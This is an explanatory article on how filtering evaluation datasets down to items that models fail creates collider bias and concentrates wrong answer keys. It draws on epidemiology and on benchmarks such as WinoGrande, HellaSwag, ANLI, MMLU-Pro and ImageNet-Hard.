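# Collider bias from filtering and selection in AI evaluation datasets

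## What a collider is, and how selecting data creates false correlations

Collider bias is a distortion in the correlation between two traits that arises from studying only cases with a particular outcome, when both traits affect that outcome. Among those cases, the traits can look related even if they are unrelated in general. Epidemiologists have known about the problem since the 1940s, mostly from studies of hospital patients and volunteers. It also affects AI evaluation, because many of the datasets researchers use to test models contain only questions that some earlier model got wrong.

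An evaluation dataset consists of items, which are single questions, images, tasks or prompts. Each item normally has an answer key, the label or reference answer that a researcher uses to mark the model's response. Dataset builders start with a pool of candidate items and discard some. In a failure screen, they run a model (the filter model) on the pool and keep only the items it gets wrong (the kept set). Real filtering procedures vary, and some use a panel of models, but the simplest version is enough to show the problem.

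A model may fail an item because the item is hard, because the answer key is wrong and the model's answer was correct, or because the item hits a weakness that other models lack. Failure is therefore a shared effect of several causes, and choosing items by whether a model failed them means selecting on that effect.

### Causal graphs and conditioning

A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), shows each variable as a point and each direct causal effect as an arrow. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses these graphs to distinguish the ways two variables can become associated, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. One variable may cause the other, or the two may share a cause. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people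 who don't, because smoking leads to both.

Suppose a gene variant and smoking each cause heart disease, and the variant doesn't affect who smokes. The two are unrelated in the general population. Among heart patients, though, people without the variant are more likely to smoke than people with it, because something else probably caused their disease. Heart disease is a collider here, meaning a variable with two or more causes. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which the arrows from those causes meet at the same point.

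The false association appears only when the analyst conditions on the collider, meaning they look at the data within a fixed value of it. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, an introduction for medical researchers, includes restricting the sample, stratifying, and adjusting by regression in its glossary definition of conditioning. A failure screen restricts the sample, so anyone who downloads the kept set has conditioned on failure before running any analysis. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug for heart disease, and studying only people who take the drug also links the gene to smoking. The same applies to a dataset that human reviewers prune after the failure screen.

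*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mechanism with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but a listener who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin is a head.

### Berkson's hospital

In the classic case, the statistician Joseph Berkson considered diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder (*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, 1946). Either disease can put a person in hospital, so the two may be associated in hospital records even if they are independent in the general population. A researcher working from those records may then propose a medical explanation for a pattern that hospital admissions produced.

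When selection creates a correlation, a negative one is a useful first guess, but it can also be positive. Most retellings of Berkson's example have a negative association, as with the coins. In *The Directions of Selection Bias*, however, Jiang and Ding (2016) point out that Berkson's own choice of admission probabilities made the two diseases positively associated in the hospital. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, likewise treat the sign as open until one knows how patients enter the sample.

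### A thousand questions

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, half need a long chain of reasoning and half use rare vocabulary. The traits are independent, so each of the four combinations has 250 questions. A model fails every question that has at least one of the traits.

| | Rare vocabulary | Common vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 250, all failed | 250, all failed |
| Short reasoning | 250, all failed | 250, all solved |

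The failure screen keeps 750 questions. Half of the 500 that need long reasoning use rare vocabulary, as do all 250 that need only short reasoning. The correlation between long reasoning and rare vocabulary was zero in the pool and is −0.5 in the kept set.

The correlation among the 750 failures appears because the 250 questions that would have balanced the table are missing. Someone who had only the failures could wrongly conclude that the question writers avoided obscure words when the reasoning was already hard, or that vocabulary and reasoning failures are two separate families that rarely overlap. A bigger dataset wouldn't help, because a million questions with the same proportions would give the same correlation of −0.5. Hernán and colleagues distinguish chance associations, which shrink as the sample grows, from structural ones like this, which don't.

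### The selection odds-ratio formula

Real models do not fail according to such a simple rule, so the general case needs probabilities. Let s11 be the probability that a question with both traits stays in the dataset, s10 the probability for a question with only long reasoning, s01 for one with only rare vocabulary, and s00 for one with neither. Under a failure screen, these selection probabilities equal the filter model's failure rates for each type of question.

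The natural measure of association here is the odds ratio, the odds of one trait when the other is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A value of 1 means no association, and values below 1 mean a negative one. If the pool holds n11, n10, n01 and n00 questions of the four kinds, its odds ratio is (n11 × n00) / (n10 × n01). After selection the expected counts are n11 × s11, n10 × s10 and so on. Put those into the same expression, separate the n's from the s's, and the result is:

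odds ratio in the kept set = odds ratio in the pool × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

Jiang and Ding prove the relation and call it well known. Chin, Foxman and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations*, derive it from Bayes' theorem and credit the epidemiologist Sander Greenland with naming the part made of s's the "selection bias factor". The factor does not depend on how common the traits are, and it does not even require causes. The philosopher Huw Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, shows this with the binary digits of two irrational numbers. He discards every position where both digits are 1, so among the positions left, a 1 in one number guarantees a 0 in the other.

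Three sets of failure rates, each for a pool with 250 questions of every kind, show how the sign comes about.

| How the traits produce failure | s11 | s10 | s01 | s00 | Factor | Rare vocabulary among long / short reasoning failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trait is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 50% / 90% |
| Both traits are needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% / 50% |
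| Failure rates multiply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 67% / 67% |

If either trait alone is enough to cause failure, the false association among the failures is negative. If failure usually takes both, the association is positive. An example is a model that handles rare words in short questions and long reasoning in plain words, but fails when a question combines rare words with long reasoning. The positive association also requires some background rate of failure, because if the model failed only questions with both traits, every failure would have both and there would be no variation to correlate. In the last row, each trait doubles the failure rate whether or not the other is present, and the false association disappears.

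A failure screen should rarely produce the case in that last row. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so if one trait alone already produces 60% failures, a second trait cannot double that rate. The factor also has s00 in its numerator, so it is lower when cases with neither trait are seldom selected. Chin and colleagues relay the observation that people with neither virus seldom have the symptoms that bring patients into a study. Similarly, a capable model seldom fails questions with neither trait.

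Jiang and Ding turn this intuition into conditions. Suppose the failure rate is g with neither trait, one trait adds a, the other adds b, and having both adds a + b. The factor is then 1 − ab / ((g + a)(g + b)), which is below 1 if both traits raise the failure rate and above 1 if one raises it and the other lowers it. The direction is the same if the effects add up on the log-odds scale, as in an ordinary logistic regression without an interaction term. For two traits that both raise the failure rate, the factor is above 1 only if their combined effect is more than multiplicative.

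Knowing the direction of the bias can help bound the true association. In a study of sudden infant death that Jiang and Ding re-examine, the odds ratio between the mother's antibiotic use and the infant's death was 1.42 in the sample. If both raised the chance of entering the study and did not reinforce each other in doing so, the true odds ratio must be at least 1.42. By the same logic, if selecting only model failures pushes a correlation downward and it is still positive among those failures, it would be larger in the full pool.

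*Beyond Berkson* (2025) identifies the point at which a third disease that also leads to hospital changes the correlation between the first two from negative to positive. This cannot happen if the third disease is independent of each of the other two and of having at least one of them. That is a strong assumption for evaluation items, because wrong answer keys may well be more common on questions that are hard to write.

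### Size, and the items a model solves

For readers who think in correlations, Nguyen and colleagues supply the covariance between two traits that were independent in the pool. With p and q as the shares of the pool that have each trait, and F as the overall failure rate, it is

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) / F² × (s11 × s00 − s10 × s01)

Among the failures in the thousand questions, the covariance between the two traits is 0.0625 / 0.5625 × (0 − 1), or −0.111, and each trait has a variance of 0.222. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation of −0.5.

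They also prove that if each of two traits raises the failure rate at each level of the other, the bias is negative among the failures, the successes, or both. Analyzing the successes instead of the failures is therefore not a way to avoid bias. In the multiplying row of the table, the failures show no bias, but the corresponding success rates are 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. These give a factor of 0.16 / 0.36, or 0.44, so the questions the model solved show a spurious negative association.

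Many traits are numbers, such as prompt length or a human rating of difficulty. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to these. In its model, the logarithm of the selection probability is the sum of a separate effect for each variable and an interaction term, which is the extra effect of the variables in combination. In a logistic regression, the bias in the coefficient equals the interaction term exactly. In a linear regression, it equals the interaction term times the residual variance of the outcome. Both biases are zero when there is no interaction. The odds ratio is unusual in staying unbiased under this condition, since the risk ratio, which compares plain probabilities, can shift even without an interaction.

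Munafò and colleagues examined the effect of selection in real data by comparing a full birth cohort with a selected part of it. In the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether the mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a sub-study of about 1,000 mother-and-child pairs, chosen because DNA samples were available at several ages, the odds ratio was 1.20. This is a modest effect, and its confidence interval (1.02 to 1.41) only just excludes 1.

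In other cases, the false correlation is smaller. *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, cites a calculation by Pizzi and colleagues. An exposure and a separate risk factor each double the chance of entering a study, and the risk factor also doubles the risk of disease. The exposure shows a relative risk of 1.02 even though it is harmless.

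A figure of 1.02 is negligible, but a failure screen selects far more strongly than a doubling does. A single trait can take an item's chance of being kept from near zero to near one, so the worked example above is probably a better guide to AI datasets than the reassuring figures from cohort studies. Epidemiologists seldom know their selection probabilities. In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) had to guess at death rates among COVID-19 patients who never reached hospital, and their corrected odds ratio for an inhaled drug ranged from 0.81 to 1.28 depending on the guess. Dataset builders who save the discarded items can instead calculate the selection probabilities from counts, then weight the kept items to represent the original pool.

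### An early use in machine learning

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) was one of the first applications of these ideas to language models, and it concerned training data. It starts from the fact that gender and date are unrelated among people in general but related among people with a Wikipedia biography. People need some notoriety to get an entry, and they need access to resources to become notorious. That access has depended on both gender and date, so it is the collider, and Wikipedia selects on notoriety, which is a consequence of access.

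McMilin tested whether language models had learned this pattern by having BERT and RoBERTa fill in the missing pronoun in bare sentences, such as one about someone being a teenager in a given year. Female pronouns became more probable for later years, with a correlation above 0.75 in every model tested. Ordering countries by gender equality gave a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

The date result alone does not establish the mechanism, because McMilin drew the causal graph from intuition and domain knowledge, and old texts may favour men for reasons other than who gets a biography. A comparison using the names of Reddit forums comes closer to a control. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. BERT's association between forum and gender was a fifth to a tenth as strong as RoBERTa's. That fits the selection account, though the forum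 names are not all gender-neutral and McMilin asks for more robust testing. A follow-up paper, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), named the effect and found no obvious trend with model size.

### Effects that resemble collider bias

Confounding comes from a common cause. If medical questions tend to need long reasoning and also to use rare words, the two traits correlate even in the unfiltered pool, and subject matter is the confounder. McMilin notes that an analyst removes confounding by conditioning on the common cause, but avoids collider bias by not conditioning on the common effect. It therefore makes sense to compare questions within one subject, whereas comparing them within the failures may create the correlation the analyst is trying to explain. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable will eventually condition on common effects as well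 as common causes.

An unrepresentative sample is a separate problem from collider bias. Among the thousand questions, the share that need long reasoning rises from 50% in the pool to 67% among the failures, so the failures alone give the wrong estimate of how common such questions are. But selection can change a share without changing associations. If failure depended only on reasoning length, s11 would equal s10, s01 would equal s00, and the selection factor would be exactly 1. IARC cites the classic study of smoking and lung cancer in British doctors, which found a real causal link even though the doctors were not a random sample of the public. The chapter adds that selection can bias an estimate without any collider if it changes the mix of cases in which an effect is strong or weak. For instance, a prompting technique that helps only with long reasoning will look better on average in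 a kept set with a higher share of long-reasoning questions.

Selection can hide correlations too. Price imagines two rare diseases in mice, both caused by genes for white hair. A laboratory that breeds only white mice will miss the connection between the diseases because it has held their common cause fixed. Statisticians call this range restriction. A test set that covers only one subject could similarly hide a correlation between reasoning length and vocabulary.

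Regression to the mean can occur with only one trait and a noisy measurement of it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing and gets 500 wrong. If it guesses again on those 500, it will get about 250 right, because the questions were selected for bad luck on the first run, not because they became easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) describes a related problem in ImageNet-v2, a rebuilt version of a well-known image-recognition test. Its makers matched new images to old ones on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who accept a given label for an image. The measured averages agreed, but nobody can measure a single image's frequency exactly, and matching on noisy values introduced a bias. One could treat luck as a second cause of the measured score, which would make the score a collider of sorts, but regression to the mean usually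 distorts an average rather than the relation between two traits of the items.

A model can also score badly on a kept set because its own mistakes were used to select the questions. If a single model is the filter and only the items it failed are kept, its original answers score zero on those items whatever its ability. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) works out the less obvious case of a panel, in which several models vote on each item. A member's vote affects whether an item is kept only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold. Such an item is kept if the member fails it and dropped if the member gets it right. If the outputs used for voting are also the ones researchers score, the member's vote can never raise its own score. This own-vote penalty doesn't require any correlation between traits, and its direction follows from the algebra, so only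 its size depends on the data.

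## How evaluation datasets are filtered by what models get wrong

Dataset builders select questions that models get wrong mainly because models become too good at existing tests. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a challenge, models solve it, and a harder one replaces it. Models needed 15 years to surpass humans on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only one year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. By 2024, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, had largely stopped separating the best models, most of which scored between 86% and 87% (Wang, Ma and colleagues, *MMLU-Pro*, 2024).

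Builders also want to remove shortcuts, which are patterns that let a model answer correctly without the skill being tested. In SNLI, a Stanford dataset for natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, trained RoBERTa on the second sentence alone, and it still got 72% right. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so the wording of the second must contain clues.

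Cost is another reason to filter. A question that every model answers correctly costs as much to write as one that distinguishes between models, which matters most when the writers are experts. Running a model over a large pool and discarding the easy items is cheap by comparison, and Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) recommend filtering partly for this reason in *SWAG*. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, would rather pay careful workers for a representative sample, check it thoroughly and accept a smaller test. He calls test sets made entirely of one system's failures "unfixably broken" as benchmarks, because making a dataset harder doesn't make it more representative of the task.

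### The common causal graph

The procedures differ in detail, but one graph fits them all:

```
real difficulty ----------+
wrong answer key ---------+
ambiguity ----------------+---> kept
filter-model weakness ----+
chance -------------------+
```

The graph includes ambiguity and chance as well as difficulty, wrong answer keys and model weaknesses. An ambiguous item has several defensible answers, but the key accepts only some of them. Chance includes lucky guesses, random sampling of outputs and random variation between training runs.

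Dataset builders usually want filtering to depend only on an item's difficulty. If it did, and items were drawn at random within each difficulty level, a researcher could recover performance on the original pool by reweighting the levels, as Mehrbakhsh and colleagues show. When other factors also affect whether an item is kept, "kept" is a collider, and its causes can become correlated among the kept items.

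Many builders add a human review, which removes some items with wrong keys or ambiguous wording. These flaws make an item more likely to survive the model filter but less likely to survive the review. A review can greatly reduce the number of errors without changing the false correlation between difficulty and key error. Suppose half the items in a pool are hard and, independently, 10% have a wrong key. A filter model fails 95% of the items with a wrong key, 80% of the hard items with a correct key and 10% of the easy items with a correct key. Among the items it fails, 19% have a wrong key, and the selection factor between difficulty and key error is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.95), or 0.125.

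If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong keys, on hard and easy items alike, wrong keys fall to 4.5% of the kept set. The factor is still 0.125, because the share of errors that reviewers miss multiplies both its numerator and denominator and cancels out. Half of the remaining wrong keys are on easy items, compared with 11% of the correct keys. If reviewers miss a larger share of errors on hard items, which seems likely, the shares no longer cancel and the factor rises.

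### AFLite: removing what a simple classifier can predict

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, in *WinoGrande*. They wanted a large test of commonsense reasoning in which a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs, called twins, that differ in a word or two that changes the answer. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

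After a human check, 53,000 questions remained, and the filtering went as follows:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those 6,000. They used the trained model to convert each of the other questions into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes its content.
2. They drew 10,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from the representations, and tested it on the rest. They did this 64 times with different random draws.
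3. Each question received a predictability score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times a classifier had to predict it.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until a round found fewer than 500 to remove. The procedure would also have stopped if fewer than 10,000 questions had remained.

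Filtering removed about 31,000 questions and left 12,282. One removed pair described a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Each question asks what "them" refers to. A classifier can answer both by matching "exciting" to the balls the monkey loved and "dull" to the blocks he ignored.

Le Bras and colleagues later defined the method's goal formally. Given a representation, a family of classifiers and a minimum size, the goal is to find the subset of the data on which the best classifier does worst on items it hasn't seen. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so AFLite approximates the solution by repeatedly removing batches of the most predictable items. The repetition matters because removing some items changes what a classifier can learn from the others. RoBERTa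 scored 72.1% on a version of SNLI filtered in a single pass with one model, and 62.6% on a version of the same size filtered over repeated rounds.

AFLite keeps or removes an item based on how often linear classifiers can predict its labeled answer from one model's representation. This rule is milder than keeping only the items that the classifiers get wrong, because an item they get right 70% of the time stays in. A low score may mean that the item has no shortcut, but it may also mean that the label is wrong, that both answers are defensible, or that RoBERTa's representation leaves out something another model would capture. A high score may mean that the item has a shortcut or that it is simply easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove easy items, and human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering.

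A wrong label doesn't always make an item more likely to stay in the dataset after filtering. In an experiment with artificial data, the same researchers planted a shortcut and flipped some of the labels. AFLite removed most of the flipped points, probably because the shortcut agreed with the flipped labels and so made them easy to predict.

AFLite also scores each sentence separately, so it can remove one twin and leave the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the surviving questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. Either way, the filter undid part of the original design, in which nearly every word appeared equally often with both answers.

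The original method filters the whole dataset before it is split into training and test items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter only the test data. They trained classifiers on the training items and used them to score the test items, with no limit on how many items one round could remove. They tried 18 filter models on four datasets, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of the test items. The remaining items included a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed.

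### SWAG and HellaSwag: replacing the wrong options

A dataset builder can also keep the question and change its wrong answers. In SWAG, the question is the start of a video caption, and the model must choose the caption's real ending from four options. For the wrong options, Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 endings per caption and selected the ones that were hardest to detect.

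SWAG first paired each caption with a small set of machine-written endings. In each round, a group of classifiers was trained on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones. On the other 20%, endings that the classifiers easily recognized as fake were replaced with ones they rated as more likely to be real. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and their accuracy fell over the rounds from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then read the real ending alongside five generated ones, and a caption normally entered the dataset only if the worker ranked the real ending first or second.

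This procedure selects wrong options rather than questions, but the graph still applies. The classifiers may misclassify a generated ending because its style is convincing or because it is a good ending. Workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely continuations. They could catch some cases where the real ending wasn't the best answer, but for most of the dataset only one worker judged each caption.

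BERT soon reached 86.7% accuracy on SWAG, and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) concluded in *HellaSwag* that BERT was mostly detecting the style of machine-written text, which the weaker classifiers had missed. For HellaSwag, they used a better text generator, made BERT the filter model and added passages from how-to articles.

The new filter also made the task hard for people, who chose the right ending for only 60% of the video captions. The researchers had workers flag realistic wrong endings and replaced them over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose during this cleanup, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from endings labeled wrong that were not really wrong.

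### Writers who try to fool a model

SWAG and WinoGrande filter text that has already been written. Other dataset builders ask people to write new items that a live model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to build ANLI, another test of natural language inference. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model had given to every label. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds.

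Two other people then checked each sentence the model appeared to get wrong, and a third settled disagreements. The test set contains only model errors that passed this check, while sentences the model got right went into the training data. The model appeared to get 18.5% of all sentences wrong, but only about half of these errors (9.5% of all sentences) were confirmed.

Repeated tries increase the role of chance. If a model makes a random slip on 5% of the sentences it would normally judge correctly, a writer with ten tries has a 40% chance of catching at least one slip without finding any real weakness. In later rounds, Nie and colleagues reduced the dependence on one model's quirks by training several copies of the model with different random seeds and choosing one at random for each turn. The copies had the same design and training data, so writers could still target their shared weaknesses.

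*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of a single training run. For its dataset, AdversarialQA, a writer asks a question about a passage and highlights the answer, then the model highlights its own. If the two overlap by more than 40% on a word-based score, the model is counted as correct and the writer must try again. This allows for small differences, such as "New York" against "New York City", but a correct answer taken from a different part of the passage still counts as a model failure. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models and discarded test questions that none of three other people could answer as the writer had.

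By construction, the BERT model used to collect the questions answered none of them exactly. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with new random seeds, it answered an average of 19.7% of the development questions exactly. Having other people check the answers couldn't have revealed this, because a question can be clear and have a correct reference answer but be in the dataset only because one training run happened to produce a model that got it wrong.

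In live collection, writers adapt each new attempt to how the filter model answered the last one, so the model's weaknesses affect both what people write and what the builder keeps. Counting the discarded items gives the selection probabilities only when the pool is fixed, which it is not here. Even a complete record of failed attempts would not be a sample of what the same people would have written without the model.

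### Counting correct answers across a panel

These datasets date from 2018 to 2020, and newer models are much stronger than the ones used to filter them. Some of the datasets are still used as tests. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that developers frequently report WinoGrande scores for new language models. GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande by 2023, compared with 79.1% for the best system when the dataset was released. Many newer benchmarks use a simpler filter, in which the builder runs several models on finished questions and counts how many get each one right.

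MMLU-Pro is the best-known example. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the original MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. The models were small even for 2024, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and four of the eight were versions of Llama 2. The researchers then added questions from other sources, used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the answer choices from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result.

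Only the questions from MMLU went through the panel, so any comparison with the newer questions also compares filtered items with unfiltered ones. The filtering also took place when questions had four choices rather than up to ten, so a question that was easy to guess then might have been hard in the new format.

The majority threshold discards a question only if at least five of the eight models answer it correctly, so lucky guesses rarely remove one. If all eight models guessed independently among four choices, at least five would be right only 2.7% of the time, and about 97% of such questions would survive. This applies equally to questions that are difficult, too vague to answer or marked with the wrong answer. However, the calculation assumes independence, and the panel's four versions of Llama 2 are likely to share knowledge and mistakes, so it provides fewer than eight independent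 votes. The later expert review could remove faulty questions but could not restore good ones that the panel had discarded.

BigCodeBench-Hard applies a similar rule to programming tasks. One of its criteria is that fewer than half of a panel of models solve the task, and it keeps 148 of the full benchmark's 1,140 tasks, according to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*. Automatic tests grade the programs, and a test that rejects valid ones makes a task look harder than it is, just as a wrong answer key does in an exam.

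The panels of models used for filtering have also grown. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models that read images make proactive suggestions, filters out samples that don't call for any. It uses 22 models from 10 families, ranging from half a billion parameters to more than a trillion, to make the result less dependent on any one model. A varied panel weakens the causal link between the filter models' weaknesses and which samples are kept. It does much less about ambiguous samples or wrong answer keys, since either can make all 22 models fail.

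### Requiring every attempt to fail

The strictest filters drop an item after a single correct answer. Some require several models to fail on the item, and others require one model to fail many times. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) describes three examples from image recognition, all modeled on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

ImageNet-A is drawn from web images that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified in all ten crops tested. The classifier chose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and an image qualified only if the classifier had low confidence in the correct one. Human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects. ImageNet-D is drawn from images that were generated with a diffusion model and that four models got wrong.

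ImageNet-Hard draws images from seven existing datasets and filters them with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It keeps an image if CLIP misclassifies all 324 zoomed crops of it, made at 36 scales and nine positions. The zooming removes images that the model misclassifies merely because the object is small or off to one side. But 324 attempts also give the model many chances to match a wrong label. Guo ran the same crops through ResNet-50 for mislabeled images whose labels the model had not matched in the standard view. For 78% of them, at least one crop produced a match, presumably because some crops happened to frame a similar object.

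Language benchmarks use the same idea. Guo counts Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-level questions, among the benchmarks that include only questions all current models fail. This rule discards more good questions when they are multiple-choice, because models can guess the answer. If eight models guess independently among four choices, all eight miss only 10% of the time, so the rule would discard about 90% of the questions that no model can actually solve. Open-ended questions are much harder to answer by luck.

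Repeated attempts reduce the influence of chance, and a varied panel of models reduces the influence of any one model's weakness, but neither corrects a wrong answer key. In Guo's tests on ImageNet, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11% of the full set.

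## Why sets of failed questions collect wrong answer keys

Filter models fail most questions with wrong answer keys but only some of those with correct keys. Keeping only the questions they fail therefore removes a larger share of the sound questions than of the faulty ones, so the proportion of wrong keys rises. This effect, called error enrichment, is a change in the makeup of the sample. It differs from collider bias but comes from the same selection, and it can fill a test of hard questions with the question writers' mistakes.

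### The enrichment formula

Let π be the share of wrong keys in the pool, c the fraction of wrong-key items that survive the screen, and f the fraction of all items that survive. A pool of N items contains πN wrong keys, of which πcN survive, and the kept set has fN items. The share of wrong keys among the survivors, θ, is therefore

θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

Wrong keys become more common whenever c, the fraction of wrongly keyed questions that the screen keeps, is larger than f, the fraction of the whole pool that it keeps. Since c can't exceed 1, the share of wrong keys in the kept set, θ, can't exceed π / f, where π is their share in the original pool. A screen that keeps half of the pool can at most double the share of wrong keys, but one that keeps a twentieth can multiply it by up to 20.

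Suppose 5% of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer key. Each filter model fails 20% of the questions with correct keys and 98% of those with wrong keys, since its answer only occasionally matches a wrong key. The builder keeps a question only if every filter model fails it, and the models fail independently within each group.

| Filters | Wrong-key questions kept | Sound questions kept | Share of pool kept | Wrong keys among survivors |
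|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 100% | 5% |
| One | 490 | 1,900 | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Two | 480 | 380 | 8.6% | 55.8% |
| Three | 471 | 76 | 5.5% | 86.1% |

The odds that a question has a wrong key start at 1 to 19, and each filter multiplies them by 0.98 / 0.2, or 4.9. After three filters, 547 questions remain that every model failed, and only 76 of them have correct keys.

Real models do not fail independently, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose 950 of the 9,500 sound questions are beyond every model, and each model independently fails one in nine of the rest. A single filter still leaves 1,900 sound questions, so the wrong share is again 20.5%. A second filter can remove only the sound questions that some model can answer. It leaves 1,056 of them, and the wrong share rises to 31%, compared with 56% when failures are independent. A third filter raises it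 to 33%. A fourth lowers it slightly, because hardly any solvable sound questions remain to be removed, while a few more wrong keys drop out by chance.

In this second version, about two-thirds of the kept set consists of the very hard questions the builder wanted. That share depends on how many sound questions none of the filter models can answer, compared with how many questions have wrong keys. Better filter models can answer more of the sound questions but don't correct the keys, so the same pool yields a kept set with a larger share of wrong keys.

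### Wrong labels in ImageNet

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate groups have since relabeled. In the main relabeling, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an image's original label as wrong if no box contains an object of that class, which is true of 11.1% of the images with a clear annotation.

The filters came from a collection of 103 public classifiers. Guo used 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet labels, to work out how enrichment grows as the screen gets stricter, and kept nearly all the others to test the result.

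| Screen applied to the validation images | Images kept | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| Four models fail (the ImageNet-D rule) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |
| CLIP fails all 324 crops (the ImageNet-Hard rule) | 3.3% | 53.6% |

About 5,400 of the images have a wrong label, and all 66 classifiers were marked wrong on roughly 1,100 of those, so c was about 21%. This is far below the 98% in the worked example because 66 models have many chances to match a wrong label. Enrichment was still strong because all 66 were marked wrong on only 1.6% of the correctly labeled images.

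A further 26% of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a model could correctly name one of them and still fail. Only 11% were what a dataset builder would want, which is correctly labeled images of a single object in which no model recognized anything. Retesting did not expose the bad labels either, because the classifiers produced the original label just 0.7% of the time on eight new random crops of each surviving image.

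Whether a label counts as wrong depends partly on who judges it. Under the other relabeling, ReaL, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, and the two relabelings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Under both, however, wrong labels are more common among the images that all 66 classifiers failed than among all images. The share of wrong labels among those failed images is even higher under ReaL, at 69%.

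### A curve for predicting enrichment

If every wrongly labeled image survived, halving the number of survivors would double the share of wrong labels. Guo found that the share rose by a factor of 1.34 when the screen added models and 1.49 when it added random crops for one model. This smaller rise would be expected if the filters are correlated, so that they keep failing the same correctly labeled images, and if the screen gradually removes wrong labels that some model matches by accident.

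The growth was regular enough to predict. For screens that require several models to fail, Guo's fitted curve is approximately

θ = 1.48 × π × f^(−0.42)

With π at 11.1% and f at 10.8%, the curve predicts 41.5% for the ImageNet-D rule, and the measured figure was 41.4%. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points across screens built from 36 classifiers not used in the fit. A version of the curve fitted to zoomed crops predicted 47.3% for the ImageNet-Hard rule, about six points too low.

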